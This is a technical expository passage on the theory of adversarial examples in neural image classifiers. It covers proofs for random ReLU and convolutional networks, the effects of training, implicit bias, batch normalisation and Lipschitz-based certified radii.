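The one-step claim holds best for ordinary networks, though only to a degree. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, one FGSM step did about two-thirds as much damage as twenty PGD steps. Goodfellow and colleagues found that other simple uses of the gradient also work, such as rotating the image, treated as a vector, by a small angle towards the gradient. The gradient at an image is clearly useful at these distances, but a single step along it can be nearly useless even when adversarial examples lie close by, as with LeNet.

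The same-region claim does not describe what FGSM does. The steady-gradient claim has been proved for random networks and has some support from measurements on robust ones, but the evidence on ordinary trained networks is hard to interpret. Near-linearity in this weaker sense explains why finding adversarial examples takes so little compute, but not why they are so close to the original image, because even an exactly linear function can have its boundary at any distance. The boundary is close when the slope is large compared with the margin, which can happen whether or not the network is nearly linear.

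## Proofs that ReLU networks with random weights have adversarial examples

Experiments on trained networks mix the effects of design, data and training. To isolate the effect of design, several mathematicians have studied networks with random weights, which is how networks usually start before training. If almost all such networks have adversarial examples, then the design alone can produce them.

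Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, explain how the results for random weights differ from geometric arguments that most inputs lie near a decision boundary. The geometric arguments depend on how the inputs are distributed and apply to every classifier. But people recognise pictures without being fooled by these perturbations, so the interesting cases are those in which some classifier is robust. The results for random weights cover these cases too, because they hold for any fixed input and therefore for any input distribution.

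In these proofs, an adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that flips the network's label and is much smaller in norm than the input. The definition does not involve correct labels because a random network's labels are arbitrary.

### A gradient step of length one

Consider a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of k ReLUs and a single output,

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aₗ max(0, wₗ·x), summed over all k units,

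whose label is the sign of f. Each output weight aₗ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The entries of wₗ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1/d, written N(0, I/d), so wₗ has a length of about 1. Let x be any fixed input of length √d, so that its entries have a root-mean-square size of 1.

The sum wₗ·x that enters each ReLU then has a standard normal distribution. Squaring f gives a product for every pair of units, but the random signs make the products of different units average to zero. The average of f² is therefore the average of max(0, z)² for a standard normal z, which is 1/2, so the output has a typical size of √(1/2), or about 0.71.

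The gradient adds up the weight vectors of the active units:

∇f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aₗ wₗ, summed over the active units.

The same cancellation gives the gradient an average squared length of 1/2, because half the units are active and each weight vector has a squared length of about 1. Its length is therefore also about 0.71, and in large networks it hardly varies from one set of weights to another.

If f were linear, the decision boundary would be at a distance of |f| / ‖∇f‖. This ratio behaves like the absolute value of a standard normal variable, so it is below 1 for 68% of random networks and below 2 for 95%. An input with as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture has d = 3,072. If those values have a typical size (root mean square) of 1, the input's length is about 55, so a step of length 1 is 1.8% of the input's length.

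A ReLU network of any depth without bias terms satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, because it is linear with no constant term within each region. Dividing |f(x)| by ‖∇f(x)‖ gives the predicted distance to the boundary, ‖x‖ |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the gradient and x. In d dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed vector, with |cos θ| around 1/√d. The predicted distance is therefore around ‖x‖/√d, the same as for a linear classifier with random weights.

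### The theorems and their conditions

So far the calculation uses the gradient only at x. Many ReLUs switch as the input moves along the step, and every switch changes the gradient. The hard part is to prove that f nevertheless keeps moving towards zero. Researchers have done this for a growing range of networks, always with a probability of success that approaches 1 as the networks grow:

- Daniely and Schacham proved it in 2020 for ReLU networks of any fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Their attack is gradient flow, which follows the gradient continuously instead of taking one step. It flips the label within a distance of ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors.
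- Bubeck and colleagues proved in 2021 that a single gradient step is enough when there is one hidden layer. With ReLUs, k must be at least about d log² d and below about exp(d^0.24). With smooth units, k need not exceed d, but it must still grow more slowly than exponentially in d.
- Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the single-step result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth. Layers can widen or narrow, as long as the narrowest is wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest.
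- Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width in 2022, so the layers only have to grow along with d. Their proof also allows almost any continuous activation function (the rule that turns a unit's sum into its output).

The upper limit on width mattered because a random network approaches a Gaussian process, a well-studied random function, as its width goes to infinity. The earlier theorems left open whether exponentially wide networks are more robust than narrower ones, and Montanari and Wu proved that they are not.

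### How the proofs control the slope

Daniely and Schacham's proof requires only that the gradient's norm stay large, even if the gradient itself changes. When a wide layer feeds a much narrower one, the random weight matrix maps the unit ball onto a set that contains a ball of some fixed radius c. This remains true when a large share of the wide layer's units are off, which effectively deletes their columns from the matrix. As long as enough units stay active, t successive matrices of this kind give a gradient norm of at least cᵗ.

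Enough units stay active because a short step cannot switch off many units whose sums are well above zero. For example, if the vector of sums in a layer moves a Euclidean distance of 3, at most 36 units can fall from 0.5 or more to zero, since 36 × 0.5² = 9. The slope therefore stays steep throughout a small ball around x, and following it downhill must bring the output to zero. The gradient may change direction along the way, so this argument requires gradient flow.

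A single step works only if the gradient keeps roughly the same direction. When m of the k units switch, the gradient changes by a sum of m weight vectors with random signs, each divided by √k. Most of this sum cancels, leaving a change of about √(m/k), so a step in an unrelated direction switches dozens of units but hardly affects the gradient. But an attacker knows the weights and might find a direction in which the changes add up instead of cancelling.

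To rule this out, Bubeck and colleagues covered the ball around x with a fine grid and bounded the change at every grid point at once. For one fixed perturbation, the component of the change in any fixed direction is a small number divided by √d. The number of grid points is exponential in d, and making the bound hold for all of them multiplies it by about √d, which cancels the division and leaves the small number. A very wide network needs a finer grid, which is why k has an upper limit.

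For points between the grid points, Bubeck and colleagues showed that at most 4d units can switch on or off between a grid point and its close neighbours. Even if an attacker picks the worst 4d units, they contribute only about √(d/k) to the gradient, times a logarithmic factor. This is negligible only if k is much larger than d, which is why the proof needs a lower limit on the width k.

Bubeck and colleagues also note that moving along a single direction can flip the label of nearly any input. Because max(0, z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, the network is the sum of a linear function, ½u·x with u = (1/√k) Σ aₗwₗ, and a remainder made of absolute values. Each part contributes half of the output's variance. Moving along u changes the linear part steadily and has little effect on the remainder, so it flips the label with a step only about √2 times as long as the gradient step.

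In a deeper network, a switch in one layer also affects the layers after it. Bartlett and colleagues wrote the change in the gradient between x and a nearby point y as a sum with one term per layer. The term for layer j is the product of the slope of the earlier layers at y, the switches in layer j, and the slope of the later layers at x. Each term is small, but the reason depends on the bottleneck, the narrowest layer before layer j. The bottleneck limits the number of dimensions in which the signal can vary, and therefore the size of the grid. If layer j is not much wider than the bottleneck, few of its units can switch, as in the proof of Daniely and Schacham. If it is much wider, many can switch but their effects cancel, as in a network with one wide hidden layer.

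Bartlett and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed input, the gradient has the same distribution as if a coin toss decided whether each unit was on or off, so its direction is completely random. This random direction and the steadiness of the gradient make the network, in their words, "locally very similar to random linear functions".

Montanari and Wu still rely on near-linearity, but only along the line that the attack follows. They calculated how a gradient step changes the sum entering each hidden unit in a two-layer network. Apart from a negligible rescaling, the change consists of random noise of order 1/√d and a shift of order 1/√k, proportional to the unit's output weight. Both are tiny in a large network, but the shifts of all the active units push the output in the same direction. Each contributes about 1/k, so together they change the output by an amount of order 1. Goodfellow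 and colleagues' argument that many small changes add up therefore applies here to hidden units instead of pixels.

Their calculation also confirms that, as a two-layer ReLU network grows, steps of length 1 and 2 flip the label with probabilities approaching the 68% and 95% given above. For the probability to approach 100%, the step length has to grow with d, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

For activation functions other than ReLU, the size of the input matters. Montanari and Wu give the example of units that output max(0, z − 1), where z is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs. If the input's norm is much smaller than √d, every z stays well below 1, so all the units output 0 and a small perturbation doesn't change the network's output.

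### Networks of realistic size

These theorems are asymptotic, and their conditions can be far from anything practical. If the unspecified constants in the ReLU theorem of Bubeck and colleagues were 1, the minimum width for a network with 3,072 inputs would be about 200,000 hidden units, while the maximum would be below 100. The proof for deeper networks makes an even more demanding assumption, that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is a constant. With C = 1, one hidden layer and a largest width of 3,072, this minimum has more than 200 digits.

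For networks of ordinary size, the evidence comes from experiments. Bubeck and colleagues generated 100 random networks of each size, tried 100 random inputs on each, and searched along the gradient for the shortest step that flipped the label. With one hidden layer, the label always flipped once d and k were above 50. The search allowed steps of up to about 14, which is longer than the input when d is 50. But the average step needed stayed about the same as d grew, while the length of the input increased as √d. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, although deeper ones had to be larger before every label flipped.

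### Very deep networks and Lipschitz constants

Random ReLU networks can be too deep to have adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if a random ReLU network with input dimension d has at least d³ layers, all of the same suitably large width, then with probability at least 0.9 its output is almost constant over all inputs of length 1, with relative variation at most of order √(log d / d). All these inputs then get the same label, so there are no adversarial examples. For d = 3,072, this would take about 29 billion layers. Nobody has worked out what happens between a fixed depth and such extreme depths.

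At any fixed input, the gradient of such a network is not small and points in a random direction, so the linear approximation predicts a boundary at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d. No boundary exists there because the gradient changes direction over much shorter distances, and the output fluctuates without reaching zero.

Lipschitz constants lead to the same conclusion. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, studied networks with L hidden layers whose weights keep the signal at about the same size from layer to layer. For wide networks whose units add no constants, they proved that the global Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm is

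√(d ln(eL)), up to a constant factor,

where e is 2.718…. The constant therefore grows with depth, though very slowly, and it is also large in the very deep networks that have no adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues make the general point that a large Lipschitz constant by itself explains neither why adversarial examples are common nor why they are easy to find. Both depend on how the function behaves near each input.

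The estimate is more informative at moderate depth. In this scaling, an input of length √d produces an output of about √d. Dividing the output by the Lipschitz constant shows that no perturbation shorter than about 1/√(ln(eL)) can flip a typical label. For six hidden layers, this minimum length is 0.6, again up to a constant factor. An attack can flip the label with a step of order 1, so the Lipschitz bound is nearly the best possible for random networks.

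The network's Lipschitz constant no longer matches that of a random linear function if the perturbation budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to the input. A linear function's constant is then its largest weight in absolute value, which is about 4 for d = 3,072 weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. Dirksen and colleagues proved that the network's constant is still of order √d, where √d is about 55, because the slope along a single input value is that steep somewhere in the input space. A random ReLU network can therefore be nearly linear around each typical input without resembling one linear function overall.

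When the units do add constants, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant still holds. For common distributions of the constants, the best known upper bound grows as √L instead of √(ln(eL)), and the true rate is unknown.

### Convolutional networks

All these theorems are about fully connected networks, in which every unit has its own weight for every output of the previous layer. Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Such a layer therefore has far fewer random weights than connections, so the earlier proofs do not apply directly.

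Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, found a proof that does not use the gradient. At each position, the input is a vector with one entry per channel (a colour picture has three: red, green and blue). Rotating all these vectors in the same way is equivalent to changing the first layer's weights to other, equally likely ones. The fixed input is therefore no more special than a random rotation of it. If a fair share of the rotated inputs get each label, an isoperimetric inequality implies that almost all of them are close to an input with the other label. (Such inequalities say that in many dimensions, a set of substantial size has nearly everything else close by.)

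This result covers convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth, with no upper limit on width. If every activation function instead satisfies σ(−z) = −σ(z), only the first layer has to be convolutional and random. There can be any number of later layers, with any weights, because reversing the sign of the input always reverses the sign of the output. The proof does not show how to find the perturbation. The guaranteed distance also depends mainly on the number of channels, and three colour channels are too few for a useful guarantee. The ReLU theorem requires the number of channels to grow faster than the logarithm of the total number of input values.

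Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that with probability at least 95%, one gradient step with length of order 1 flips the label a random convolutional network assigns. If most input values are not close to zero, this length is about ‖x‖ divided by the square root of the number of input values, which is essentially the shortest distance possible. The hardest part was bounding how much a random convolution can stretch a signal. They did this with a Fourier transform, which splits the convolution into small blocks that do not interact.

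Daniely and Mehalel's theorem requires a fixed depth, and the number of channels must not grow too much from layer to layer. The activation function must be twice differentiable, which excludes ReLUs but allows smoothed versions of them. It must also be steep at z or at −z for every z, which excludes sigmoids because they flatten at both ends. Daniely and Mehalel only conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLUs.

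### What follows for trained networks

Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as confirming Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis. This is largely justified for random networks of fixed depth, where near-linearity makes a single step enough. Near-linearity matters less for the existence of adversarial examples, since Daniely and Schacham needed only a steep slope and Daniely's rotation argument uses no slope.

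The boundary is close to x because random weights make the gradient almost perpendicular to x. Training can instead align the gradient with the difference between the classes. This happened in the linear classifier for Tanay and Griffin's half-noise images, and the classifier's boundary was far from every image.

A theorem about almost all weights may also not apply to the weights that training finds. Almost no random network can recognize digits, yet training regularly produces networks that can. Training might likewise find robust networks, even if they are just as rare among random ones. The theorems also assume that the input is fixed before the weights are chosen at random, whereas a trained network's weights depend on the training images.

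Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks remain nearly linear when they are trained from random weights. Daniely and Schacham ran a small experiment on trained networks with two to eight layers and 100 neurons in each hidden layer. They trained the networks to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, after rescaling every image to a length of √784 = 28. For most of the 1,000 digits they tried, gradient descent found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units. That is somewhat further than the typical distance of 1 for random weights, but still small compared with 28. Because the attack took many steps, the experiment does not show whether the trained networks were still nearly linear.

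## Why training leaves networks sensitive

Training starts from random weights, and nearly all the random networks of fixed depth described above have adversarial examples. Training then changes the weights many thousands of times and can sometimes produce a robust network, as PGD training does on MNIST. Ordinary training rarely does, because the usual loss rewards only correct and confident labels on the training images, and many networks with very different input gradients achieve that equally well. The one that training produces depends on the starting weights, the path of gradient descent, the network's components and the patterns in the data.

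### Gradients that grow with the number of pixels

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected one step in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about dimension. That argument held the average weight magnitude m fixed as the number of inputs d grew, so the effect of an ℓ∞ attack, εmd, grew in proportion to d. In practice, standard initialization gives the weights a variance proportional to 1/d, which keeps a unit's sum at the same typical size however many inputs it has. The average weight magnitude then shrinks as 1/√d, so the effect of the attack grows only as √d.

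Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same holds for ReLU networks of any depth, with fully connected or convolutional layers. They assumed that each weight has mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit, that weights are uncorrelated within a unit and independent between layers, and that each ReLU is off half the time regardless of the weights. The derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel is then a sum over all the paths that lead from the pixel to the logit, and each active path contributes the product of its weights. In the average of the squared derivative, the products of different paths cancel. With one hidden layer of h units, h paths start at each pixel, so the average is

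h × (2/d × 1/2) × (2/h × 1/2) = 1/d.

Each bracket is the variance of a weight times the probability that the unit it leads to is on. Extra layers add more paths but also more small factors, and the two effects cancel exactly, so each derivative has a typical size of 1/√d. The ℓ2 norm of the gradient therefore doesn't depend on d, but its ℓ1 norm, which determines how much damage an ℓ∞-bounded perturbation can do, grows as √d.

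These assumptions describe a network before training, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained ones. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by repeating each pixel, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of weights at each size. After ordinary training, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on test images still grew linearly with √d, which is eight times as large at 256 pixels per side as at 32. The networks for larger images were also more vulnerable to PGD attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range. Accuracy on unperturbed images was the same at every size.

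Copying pixels adds no information, and Tanay and Griffin had found that enlarging MNIST digits made a linear SVM no easier to fool. The two results are compatible because the two kinds of training treat the copies differently. If s identical copies replace each pixel, a classifier can give each copy 1/s of the original weight, which leaves its scores and the ℓ1 norm of its weights unchanged. An SVM does this automatically because its weight vector is a weighted sum of training pictures, in which the copies are always equal.

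Random starting weights differ from copy to copy. On any enlarged picture, only the sum of the s weights matters, and this sum has the same typical size as the original weight. The differences between the copies' weights have no effect on the score of any enlarged picture, but an attacker can change each copy separately. Each weight has 1/√s of the original size and there are s times as many, so the ℓ1 norm is √s times as large. All the growth comes from directions in which the pictures never vary. (This calculation is for a unit connected to every pixel, so it describes the convolutional networks of the experiment only roughly.)

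The effect of PGD training fits this explanation. The training reduced and eventually removed the growth of vulnerability with image size, and accuracy barely fell until that growth had nearly disappeared, as if the networks had learned to average the copies. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then took real ImageNet photographs from 12 classes and shrank them instead of enlarging them. Vulnerability again grew with image size, but PGD training achieved a better combination of accuracy and robustness at full resolution than on the shrunken versions. Genuine extra pixels therefore help a network if training suppresses the surplus sensitivity.

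During ordinary training, the loss gradient shrank on the training pictures and stopped depending on their size. On test pictures it grew, and it still scaled as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggested that away from the training pictures, networks return to the large gradients they started with. The loss gradient is an imperfect measure of sensitivity, because it almost vanishes on pictures the network classifies confidently and correctly, however steep the logits are. But the attacks on test pictures confirm that vulnerability rose late in training, while the ordinary error rate was still falling.

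Layers that average neighbouring outputs in blocks of a reduce the initial gradient by a factor of √a, because their weights are 1/a instead of random values of about 1/√a. After training, networks with these layers were more robust than similar networks without them, but less so than the theory predicted. Their gradients had grown to about ten times their initial size.

### Directions that the training data never use

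The copied pixels illustrate a general fact about gradient descent. For a unit in the first layer, the derivative of the loss on a training picture x with respect to the unit's weight vector is a number times x. Every update is therefore a weighted sum of training pictures. This is why training never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to the data's subspace in the near-linearity proof of Melamed and colleagues. In MNIST, for example, some pixels near the corners are black in every training picture, so the derivative of the loss with respect to their weights is zero, and those weights keep their random starting values.

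The random two-layer network described earlier, whose gradient has a length of about 0.71, shows how much sensitivity training can leave. Suppose the pictures have 3,072 input values but lie in a 1,000-dimensional subspace. On average, 2,072/3,072 of the gradient's squared length is then perpendicular to the subspace, so the perpendicular part has a length of 0.58. If training changes neither the output weights nor the share of active units, this part remains. For a picture whose margin has grown to 3 during training, the predicted boundary would still be about 5 away in a perpendicular direction, compared with the picture's length of 55. Tests on ordinary pictures could not reveal this, because none of them vary in that direction.

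Smaller initial weights reduce this sensitivity. Halving the initial first-layer weights halves the perpendicular part of the gradient, while training still builds up the part within the subspace to whatever size is needed. Weight decay also helps, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step and the loss restores only the part within the subspace. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, each step multiplies the perpendicular part by 0.99995. This leaves 61% of its starting size after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 100,000.

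Real photographs don't lie exactly in a flat subspace, but they vary very little in many directions. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, tested whether adversarial examples leave the set of realistic pictures. They trained a generative model to reconstruct pictures from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), then measured the distance between each adversarial example and its reconstruction. The distance was larger for ordinary networks than for adversarially trained ones, and training against stronger attacks reduced it further. They conjectured that adversarial training undoes boundary tilting. However, a generative model may fail to reproduce realistic fine detail, so a large distance does not prove that a perturbation points away from real pictures.

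### Why small weights can make a network fragile

Weight decay reduces leftover randomness, but networks that fit the data with small weights are not always robust. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks trained with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Their proof builds on an earlier theorem about where such training ends. Suppose the loss is logistic and training has reached a point where the network classifies every training example correctly. If training then continues forever, the weights grow without limit but their proportions settle down. In the limit, the proportions match those of a solution to the first-order conditions for this problem:

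minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where θ contains all the network's weights and constants, and yᵢ is +1 or −1. (Such a solution need not be the true minimum.) Researchers call this tendency an implicit bias, because nothing in the loss asks for small weights.

In a linear classifier, this bias helps robustness, because the shortest w that keeps every margin at 1 or more also puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. In a network, the weights of both layers count towards ‖θ‖, so minimizing ‖θ‖ no longer guarantees that the boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

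An example with clusters, adapted from one that Vardi and colleagues give for single points, shows how. Take pictures with d = 1,000,000 pixels and 800 clusters, of which 400 have the label +1 and 400 have −1. The cluster centres μ₁, …, μ₈₀₀ each have a length of 1,000 and are at right angles to one another, and every picture lies at a distance of about 1 from its centre. Centres are 1,414 apart, so a classifier has no need to be sensitive to small changes. Three networks give the right output, +1 or −1, at every centre:

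- **Thresholds:** the network has one unit per cluster, which computes max(0, 2μⱼ·x/d − 1), and its output weight is the cluster's label.
- **No thresholds:** each unit computes max(0, μⱼ·x/d) instead.
- **Merged:** the network has only two units. One applies a ReLU to the sum of μⱼ·x/d over all positive clusters and the other does the same for the negative clusters.

| Network | Units | Sum of squared weights and constants | Distance from a centre to the boundary |
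|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 800 | 1,600 | at least 500 |
| No thresholds | 800 | 1.6 | 50 |
| Merged | 2 | 0.08 | 35 |

(Doubling a unit's output weight and halving its incoming weights and constant leaves the network's output unchanged, so the third column gives the smallest sum that each network can have after such rescaling.)

In the network with thresholds, only one unit is on at each centre, and a perturbation must have a length of at least 500 to switch that unit off or another on. Without thresholds, each of the other units has a sum of exactly zero, so even a tiny perturbation can switch them on. Adding 1/400 of every negative centre to a positive picture raises the output of each of the 400 negative units by 1/400. Together, these increases cancel the picture's own output of 1. This perturbation has a length of only 1,000 × √400 / 400 = 50. In the merged network, the attacker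 can also subtract a little of every positive centre, which reduces the required length to 35.

The robust network needs a sum of squares 20,000 times as large as the merged network's, mainly because of its constants. The pictures are such long vectors that incoming weights with a length of 0.001 or 0.002 are enough, whereas a threshold needs a constant of 1.

These three networks are hand-built, so they don't show where training would end. Vardi and colleagues proved that when the training pictures are nearly at right angles to each other and both labels are reasonably common, every solution to the first-order conditions is fragile. With m training pictures, a perturbation with a length of order √(d/m) flips the label of any of them. To build it, the attacker subtracts the sum of the negative training pictures from the sum of the positive ones and scales the difference. The attacker then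 subtracts this perturbation from positive pictures and adds it to negative ones. The result holds for any number of hidden units. Yet a network with one unit per training picture can keep every label correct under perturbations with a length up to order √d.

The proof uses the fact that under the first-order conditions, each hidden unit's weight vector is a weighted sum of training pictures. It has three steps:

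1. Every training picture ends up with an output of exactly +1 or −1.
2. Subtracting the perturbation from a positive picture cannot raise the sum of any unit with a positive output weight.
3. The subtraction raises the sum of every unit with a negative output weight. The first part of the perturbation brings any negative sums up to zero, and the rest increases the total output of these units by at least 2. The network's output therefore falls from 1 to −1 or lower.

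The theorem allows only about d training pictures if they are at right angles to each other, and only about √d if they are random. It also covers only perturbations of the training pictures. Vardi and colleagues experimented with up to d^1.5 random training points with random labels. At least 92% of the points were at or near the minimum margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the network's label for all of these. Networks with 100 to 8,000 hidden units were about equally fragile. But random labels have no pattern to learn, so these networks had only memorised their examples.

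*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to clustered data and new pictures. If the cluster centres are nearly at right angles to one another and there are not too many clusters, gradient flow leads to a network that classifies new pictures accurately but can be fooled by a perturbation much shorter than √d. The training set can be far larger than d, but need only be somewhat larger than the number of clusters. The perturbation depends on the clusters and not on the particular network, so it also fools other networks trained on such data. The 800 clusters of the example satisfy the paper's conditions.

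This fragility requires many clusters. With k clusters, the merged network's boundary is √(d/k) from each centre. For k = 2, this is 707, which is half the distance between the centres and the largest distance that any classifier can guarantee for both. The distance shrinks when one unit adds up many separate signals, because the attacker can then change each of them slightly.

These theorems describe the limit of endless training, which networks approach very slowly. Vardi and colleagues had to keep increasing the learning rate until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. Practical training stops much sooner, when the weights may still contain a part perpendicular to the training data, left over from their random starting values. In the limit, the weights have no such part. Weight decay reduces the sensitivity this leftover part causes, but it also favours the small-weight solutions that are fragile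 in the clustered example.

### Changing the activation function

The advantage of merging clusters depends on how a ReLU responds to partial overlap. A ReLU without a constant outputs ‖w‖‖x‖ cos θ when θ, the angle between the weight vector and the input, is less than 90°. Suppose each unit used cos³ θ instead. A unit devoted to one cluster has cos θ = 1 at its centre, so the network without thresholds would still have a sum of squares of 1.6. A unit that merges 400 clusters has cos θ = 1/20 at each centre, and cubing this gives 1/8,000. The merged network would need much larger weights to compensate, which would raise its sum of squares from 0.08 to 32.

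The network with one unit per cluster now has the smaller weights and is also robust. Slight overlaps with 400 negative centres now have little combined effect, because the cube of each is tiny. The nearest boundary point is 707 from the centre, halfway to a centre with the other label. This comparison shows that small weights make a network fragile only in combination with units that respond in proportion to small overlaps, as ReLUs do. In that respect it supports the linear explanation, with hidden features in place of pixels. It does not prove that gradient descent would find the robust network.

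### Batch normalisation

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers. During training, such a layer subtracts the mean of each unit's outputs over a batch of pictures and divides by their spread, so that all units work on a similar scale. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that this normalisation can make the network's Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth, even when no weight matrix stretches any vector.

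In this analysis, the input is the whole batch, written as a matrix with a row for each picture and a column for each feature. Each layer multiplies this matrix by a weight matrix and rescales every column to length 1. The basic version leaves out the mean subtraction and the activation function.

The amplification is easy to calculate with two features. Let p and q be their columns, each of length 1 and almost equal, so that the features nearly agree on every picture. Let the weight matrix be the rotation that produces the columns (2p + q)/√5 and (2q − p)/√5. Because p and q are almost equal, the first has length about 3/√5 and the second about 1/√5. Normalisation turns them into (2p + q)/3 and 2q − p, which differ by (5/3)(p − q). Each such layer therefore widens the gap by two-thirds. As long as the gap remains small, ten layers multiply it by 165 and twenty by about 27,000. If p and q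 are exactly equal, they stay equal at every layer, so a batch in which they are equal and one in which they differ slightly can end up far apart.

The general proof also compares two batches. In the first, some feature is an exact linear combination of the others, so the matrix doesn't have full rank. No layer can change this, because neither rotating nor rescaling the columns can raise the rank. The second batch is very close to the first but has full rank. Soleymani and colleagues show that each layer's rotation can be chosen to spread this batch more evenly over all directions, by at least a fixed factor per layer, until it is almost perfectly even. The batches start at a distance of order e^(−γL), for some positive γ, and are a fixed distance apart after L layers. Adding a linear classifier at the end turns this into an adversarial example, where an exponentially small perturbation overcomes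 a margin that does not shrink with depth.

The theorem also holds with mean subtraction and, in a specially arranged case, with ReLUs, where a constant added to every unit's sum keeps all the ReLUs active.

In this simplified model, even a single layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, because a column of length t and its opposite are 2t apart before normalisation and 2 apart afterwards, however small t is. Real software prevents this by adding a small number to the denominator. The two-feature example is more informative because its columns are never close to zero.

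After training, batch normalisation uses stored averages, so a picture's label no longer depends on the rest of the batch. The amplification can still persist. If the two features nearly agree on typical pictures, the stored scaling factors are about the same as before, and a difference between the features in a single picture still grows by a factor of 5/3 per layer. The whitening in Tanay and Griffin's experiment similarly magnified directions in which the data hardly varied.

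Training may not produce such weights. Soleymani and colleagues chose the weights for their two-feature experiment layer by layer to make the batch as even as possible. With these weights, the specially constructed pair of inputs separated exponentially, but randomly chosen nearby pairs hardly separated.

They also tested trained networks, including a 56-layer network for CIFAR-10, with several kinds of random noise of equal energy, treating each picture as a matrix of pixels. The least harmful kind changed only the strength of patterns already in the picture. Independent noise in each pixel, which raises the rank of the matrix, reduced accuracy and margins much sooner. This matches their prediction, but noise that shifted whole rows or columns was also harmful, even though it barely raised the rank. The theory also concerns the rank of a batch, not of a single picture, and random noise is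 not an adversarial attack.

In a comparison on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, networks with batch normalisation often remained accurate at low noise levels, then lost accuracy more abruptly than similar networks without it. This suggests that normalisation affects sensitivity, but not that trained networks have the exponential instability in the theorem.

Batch normalisation also changes the effect of weight decay, because multiplying all the weights that feed a normalised layer by the same number does not change the layer's output. Weight decay can then reduce sensitivity only by shrinking the part of the weights perpendicular to the data relative to the rest.

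### Fragile features as a rival explanation

In the explanations so far, sensitivity is a by-product of how people build and train networks. Ilyas and colleagues instead attribute it to fragile features in the data. Networks learn to use these features, like the weak ones in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, because they improve accuracy. On this account, an adversarial perturbation adds real evidence for the wrong class, though a person cannot see it.

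The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Prediction | Leftover random weights | Bias towards small weights | Fragile features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations fool networks with other starting weights | hardly ever | yes | yes |
| Perturbations carry information about the wrong class | no | yes | yes |
| Removing the sensitivity lowers accuracy | no | not in the clustered example | yes |

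The test of the first prediction suggests that leftover random weights are not the whole explanation. They would point in unrelated directions in two separately trained networks, so perturbations made for one network should fool the other about as often as random noise does. In the 2013 experiment with two halves of MNIST, they fooled the other network far more often than random noise did.

The second prediction concerns a new network trained on pictures that have each been perturbed towards a wrong class and labelled with that class. This network should do better than chance on ordinary pictures if the perturbations consist of predictive features, but not if they only exploit random weights, because they would then contain no information about the classes. The test does not distinguish fragile features from the bias towards small weights, since the perturbation in the clustered example is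 made of cluster centres and so also contains information about the classes.

The two explanations differ on whether a robust network must be less accurate. In the clustered example, a robust network with the same number of units is just as accurate, but training fails to find it. If networks need fragile features for their last few percentage points of accuracy, every robust network must lose those points. Experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give some evidence for both explanations. PGD training first removed much of the sensitivity with almost no loss of accuracy, but further reductions lowered accuracy. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was also less accurate on unperturbed images than the ordinary one.

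The fragile-features account predicts this loss of accuracy, but the loss could have other causes. Robust training may need more pictures than ordinary training, or the network may be too small to fit the data smoothly. People recognise these pictures without reacting to such perturbations, so high accuracy cannot require fragile features. Using them may still be the easiest way for a network with a limited training set to reach high accuracy.

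## What a Lipschitz bound guarantees, and how it is computed

A Lipschitz bound gives a lower limit on the distance from a particular image to its nearest adversarial example. This limit is a certified radius, within which no attack can change the label. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on the distance, because a better attack might find a closer example.

### From a margin to a certified radius

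Let z(x) be the vector of logits, L its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm, and M the margin of the predicted class c at x. Suppose that a perturbation δ changes the label from c to j, and let Δ = z(x + δ) − z(x) be the change in the logits. Class j started at least M below class c and has caught up, so

Δⱼ − Δ_c ≥ M.

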